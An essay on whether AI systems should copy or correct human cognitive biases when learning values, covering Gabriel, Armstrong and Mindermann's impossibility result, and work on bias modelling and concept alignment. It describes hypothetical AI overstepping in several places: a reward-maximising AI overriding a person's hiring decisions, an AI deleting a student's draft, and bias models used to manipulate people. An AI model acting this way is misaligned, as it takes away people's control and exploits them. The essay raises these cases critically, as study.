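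Gabriel gives three reasons not to align AI with people's revealed preferences. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, they sometimes want to harm or restrict others, and people who have had little may ask for less than they deserve. Severe hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate rewards far too much weight, can cause the first problem. In a simple version, people divide a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. They then value $110 in 31 days at $110/32, or $3.44, and $100 in 30 days at $100/31, or $3.23, so they plan to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth $100 to them and the $110 only $55, so they take the $100. An AI that tries to satisfy their revealed preferences faces two contradictory choices.

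An AI aligned with informed preferences would stop favouring elite degrees if the manager's habit rests on a mistake, such as underestimating other graduates after hardly ever hiring any. But if the manager simply likes prestige, more information may not change that preference. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a rational, fully informed person can have any aim. To find informed preferences, the AI also has to apply what Gabriel calls a "corrective lens" to the choices it observes, and someone has to decide what to correct.

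Hiring elite graduates may be in the manager's interest, since it protects them from blame if a new employee does badly, but Gabriel points out that people aren't entitled to do everything that is in their interest. The applicants have claims too. Gabriel favours values as the target partly because moral principles can take account of such claims and still leave room for the user's directions. If the AI were aligned with values, the manager's belief in varied education would normally outweigh the habit of hiring elite graduates. Of the six targets, only revealed preferences require an AI to reproduce a bias just because a person shows it.

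### Biases that people disown

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict the person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. An assistant that used the model to order more cigarettes would match the person's behaviour but act against their wish to quit.

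Many cognitive biases resemble smoking in this respect. Someone who judges "feminist bank teller" more likely than "bank teller", and then accepts that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, has no obvious reason to want an AI to repeat the error. Keswani and colleagues found wide support in a survey for AI that corrects its user's biases. They therefore want a system to reflect reasoning that users endorse, not just patterns in users' judgments.

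Keswani and colleagues suggest that the AI show the hiring manager the conflict, privately and without blame, and ask why it exists. The manager can then decide whether to change the model or the decisions. Users could also mark reasoning they want the AI to avoid, including habits that appear only when they are tired or stressed, and see how the AI avoids it. They say there is little evidence yet on how best to do this.

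Asking people won't always work, because the stated value may be the less genuine one. The manager might praise varied education only because it sounds good. Reflection can also be unstable. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that people overlook their own biases and that the order of questions can change how they describe their values. An AI may therefore get different answers about which biases to remove, depending on when it asks and how it words the question.

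### Biases that may express values

People might defend some of the patterns that psychologists call biases. Suppose one doctor gives a patient a drug knowing it will be fatal, and another knowingly withholds a drug that would have saved a patient. If only outcomes matter, the two choices are equally bad, and judging the first more harshly is omission bias. But many people believe killing is worse than letting die, and may still believe it after careful thought.

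Gabriel doesn't discuss omission bias, but the paper's account of rights helps explain this view. On one understanding, rights are "side-constraints", limits on what anyone may do to a person even to bring about a better result. For example, it could be wrong to punish an innocent person as a scapegoat even if that prevented violence. Someone who accepts such limits has a reason to distinguish between causing a harm and failing to prevent one. Anyone who calls this distinction a bias is assuming a moral theory on which it doesn't matter.

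The Linda problem is different because its standard is a rule of probability that hardly anyone would reject. Other cases fall in between. In the Allais paradox, people first choose between these two options:

- $1 million for certain
- a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing

In one experiment, people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million, and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many take the chance of $5 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. On the standard theory of rational choice, removing the same thing from both shouldn't change which is better, so these people contradict themselves. But perhaps they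 care about certainty itself. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

So matching human "biases" can be part of value alignment when the pattern expresses something people would stand by, though not every such pattern does. A person can endorse the distinction between acts and omissions without endorsing every judgement based on it. If someone condemns an action under one description and accepts it under another description of the same facts, the difference probably comes from the wording rather than the person's values. The language models that showed a stronger omission bias than people did were not matching people's values either, even if the human bias does express a value.

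Engineers could also settle the question by how they build an AI, without anyone noticing. Gabriel thinks systems that maximise a reward are probably easier to align with moral theories that maximise good outcomes than with theories based on rights. Such systems may treat a moral limit as an obstacle to a better result.

### Why behaviour can't separate biases from values

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an AI can't work out which of the hiring manager's habits are biases from behaviour alone, however long it watches. They model a person as a reward function R, which records how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

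Suppose the manager repeatedly chooses between two equally qualified applicants and always picks the one with an elite degree. This pattern has at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Reward for elite applicant | Reward for other applicant | How the manager chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Perfectly irrational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
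| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the elite applicant regardless |

An AI that accepted the first explanation would hire elite graduates for the manager. If it accepted the second, it would avoid them, and if it accepted the third, it would have no reason to do either. The first two explanations are an instance of a general rule. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p by

−p(R) = p(−R)

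If we give the opposite planner the opposite reward, the two minus signs cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R)

The two pairs therefore produce the same behaviour in every possible situation, so more observation can't separate them. A wrong guess could lead to a large loss. If we assume nothing about how rational the person is, then whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the AI's worst-case loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

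When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that simplicity favours the crude explanations in the table over a more sensible one, for example that the manager values varied education but is swayed by prestige. The sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears. For anchoring, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is mostly qualitative.

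Looking inside a system may help us identify the goals and beliefs behind its behaviour. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and decides to match Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his cards are better. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it bets when those chances are good or bad. But we would first have to know what the parts of the program represent, which is much harder to work out for a human brain.

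### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

One critic objected that the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would apply to physics. We could split the history of the universe into starting conditions and laws of nature in absurd ways, such as a single "law" stating that everything happens exactly as it did, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The critic added that the sensible explanation of a person might be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce that person's behaviour.

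The second point is a fair criticism of the claim about complexity, but it doesn't address the two minus signs. The comparison with physics also leaves out a difference in purpose. If two theories always make the same predictions, someone who only wants predictions can use either. But an assistant has to act on one part of its explanation, the reward, and the opposite reward would lead it to do the opposite. The follow-up essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a similar distinction, arguing that we attribute preferences to people in this sense so that we can satisfy those preferences, not so that we can better predict what people will do.

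A more practical reply is to add assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two. One was that people are close to rational, which rules out the perfectly irrational manager. The other was that what people want in some tasks is already known, so the AI can learn their biases there and use them to infer what people want in other tasks. In tests on simulated people with various biases, learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network that learned them planned imprecisely, which lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists know about human biases.

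People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Their result is therefore compatible with an AI learning what people want, but it shows that someone has to supply a judgement about which human patterns to respect, and that no amount of behavioural data can replace that judgement.

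An AI that simply imitates the manager avoids the problem, because it never has to separate the manager's values from the manager's biases. This is probably the best argument for copying both. The behaviour the AI copies already reflects the manager's values, whatever they are.

Imitation has limits, though. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer learning a reward to imitating people when a system has to outperform them or work in new situations. A system that imitated the manager would also pass over the same applicants.

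Correction is also risky because, as Armstrong and Mindermann show, an AI trying to maximise an irrational person's reward can gain by overriding that person's decisions. The manager might get a more varied workforce this way but lose any say in hiring. Their mathematics doesn't yet account for self-determination, which is a good reason to prefer Keswani and colleagues' proposal that the AI ask first.

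### Knowing a bias without having it

An AI needs an accurate model of a bias to recognise or correct it. Evans and colleagues built such a model for people who discount hyperbolically and may have false beliefs. In one of their examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and stops there instead.

For example, suppose donuts give Alice 8 units of pleasure on arrival and 6 units of regret one step later, while the café gives her 3 units of pleasure on arrival and 3 more one step later. The donut shop is three steps away and the café is five steps away. Alice divides each amount by 1 plus the number of steps until she gets it.

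| Where Alice is | Value of donuts | Value of café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8/4 − 6/5 = 0.80 | 3/6 + 3/7 = 0.93 |
| Outside the donut shop | 8/1 − 6/2 = 5.00 | 3/3 + 3/4 = 1.75 |
| Without discounting | 8 − 6 = 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

At the start, Alice prefers the café and doesn't foresee changing her mind. Beth has similar preferences but knows her own weakness, so she takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. A method that assumes people are rational apart from random mistakes could not easily explain either route.

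Evans and colleagues' method infers the preferences, beliefs and biases that best explain such routes. In one test, a simulated person chose donuts twice and the café once. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without this bias concluded that the person preferred donuts. That probability is not much above 0.5, and it depends on how likely the method assumed random slips to be. But people reasoned similarly. When 120 participants saw routes like Alice's and Beth's, along with earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation.

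The method can model hyperbolic discounting without discounting hyperbolically itself, but it does need to model the right bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. An AI that blamed hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

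In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) propose a wider research programme on AI that models, understands and possibly replicates human biases. They select 20 biases and ask how each might matter. An AI could notice when people are likely to commit the conjunction fallacy and offer an alternative, or recognise when hyperbolic discounting keeps someone on social media. It could also learn to place decoys, which are deliberately worse options that make another option look better. Casinos and advertisers already exploit human biases, so an accurate model of them can be used to manipulate people as well as to help them.

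Gulati and colleagues suggest building biases into AI. Their best evidence is a spam filter that used two human reasoning tendencies to learn better from small, unbalanced datasets. Those tendencies act as inductive biases, and their success is no reason to copy the errors people make in the Linda problem.

### Shared concepts without shared errors

An AI can also misread people because its concepts differ from theirs. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane without knowing what a bike lane is. An observer who doesn't realise this might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

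In a longer example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, but Alice thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she knows the way and concludes that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues' method considers both what Alice wants and how she pictures the streets. They prove that the possible loss from ignoring her picture is at most

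γ × largest reward / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

where γ is the weight on each future step relative to the one before, and the mismatch is how far her picture differs from reality. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the number multiplying the largest reward and the mismatch rises from 90 to 9,900, so small misunderstandings can matter much more when people plan far ahead.

Rane and colleagues tested this on simple mazes with shortcuts that some simulated walkers didn't notice. In the hardest case, a walker reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, because the other two required shortcuts the walker didn't notice. The standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the new method inferred the right one. Of 100 human participants, 70% also got it right, compared with at least 98% in the three easier cases. The researchers had specified for the new method which feature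 walkers might overlook, but a real street has far too many such features to list by hand.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can align their values. The maze experiment supports a slightly different claim. The successful method represented both the shortcuts and the fact that the walker had missed them. It needed to represent the walker's limited picture of the maze, but didn't need to adopt it.

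Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like representations help an AI learn values safely. Suppose a household robot steals candy and its owner gives it a score of −1. In the simplest version of their model, the robot predicts the score of a new action by multiplying −1 by the action's similarity to stealing candy. If the robot rates shoplifting as 0.9 similar, it predicts −0.9 and avoids shoplifting. If it rates the similarity at 0.1, it predicts only −0.1 and may have to shoplift before it learns that its owner objects.

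Wynn and colleagues collected people's ratings of 50 actions on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. They then gave simple learning programs similarity judgements from various language models. Programs given more human-like judgements generally earned higher scores, took fewer harmful actions while learning, and did better on 25 actions they hadn't tried before. However, human-like judgements gave no significant advantage on new actions when the programs were learning how difficult people found each action. They also weren't the best choice for learning the length of each action's description, which has nothing to do with values.

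Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations "helpful (although not sufficient)", which seems right. The language models differed in many ways besides how human-like they were, and the ratings came from English speakers in the United States. The experiment also rewarded the programs for doing what people approve of, whereas a fraudster could use the same understanding of honesty to seem honest.

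More recent work suggests that an AI may need to learn how people's values fit together as well as which concepts people use. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises methods that reduce values to a single score, because the score leaves out the hierarchy among those values. If the hiring manager favours elite degrees only to avoid blame for a bad choice, a high score for elite degrees doesn't show that aim. An AI that understood the aim could suggest a trial period instead.

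*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes systems that share our values from systems whose actions merely align with them. It warns that a machine that was a genuine moral agent might have different values from ours. Shared concepts therefore seem useful for learning human values, and perhaps necessary if "shared" means that the AI can represent a person's concepts. The AI doesn't need to share human errors, because it can represent them as errors.

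### Simulating people

An AI should reproduce human biases when it is used to simulate people. A researcher who asks a model to stand in for 100 of Tversky and Kahneman's students wants about 85 of the simulated students to judge "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller". A model that answered correctly every time would fail at this task, and so would one that exaggerated the bias, as some language models do.

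AI developers need such simulations too. Jo and colleagues describe training methods in which a language model plays the user for a whole conversation, so that an assistant can learn which replies lead to good results later. They object that these methods usually assume users know what they want. Some real users ask for a finished essay before they have decided what to argue, and an assistant can't learn to help them if simulated users never do this.

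In Gabriel's terms, a simulator that reproduces these biases is following the researcher's instructions and intentions, even if the people it imitates would not endorse the biases. A company testing a new application form could reasonably ask an AI to play the hiring manager, including the manager's preference for elite degrees. If the same AI were shortlisting real applicants, it would need to stop playing the manager and find out whether the manager endorses that preference.
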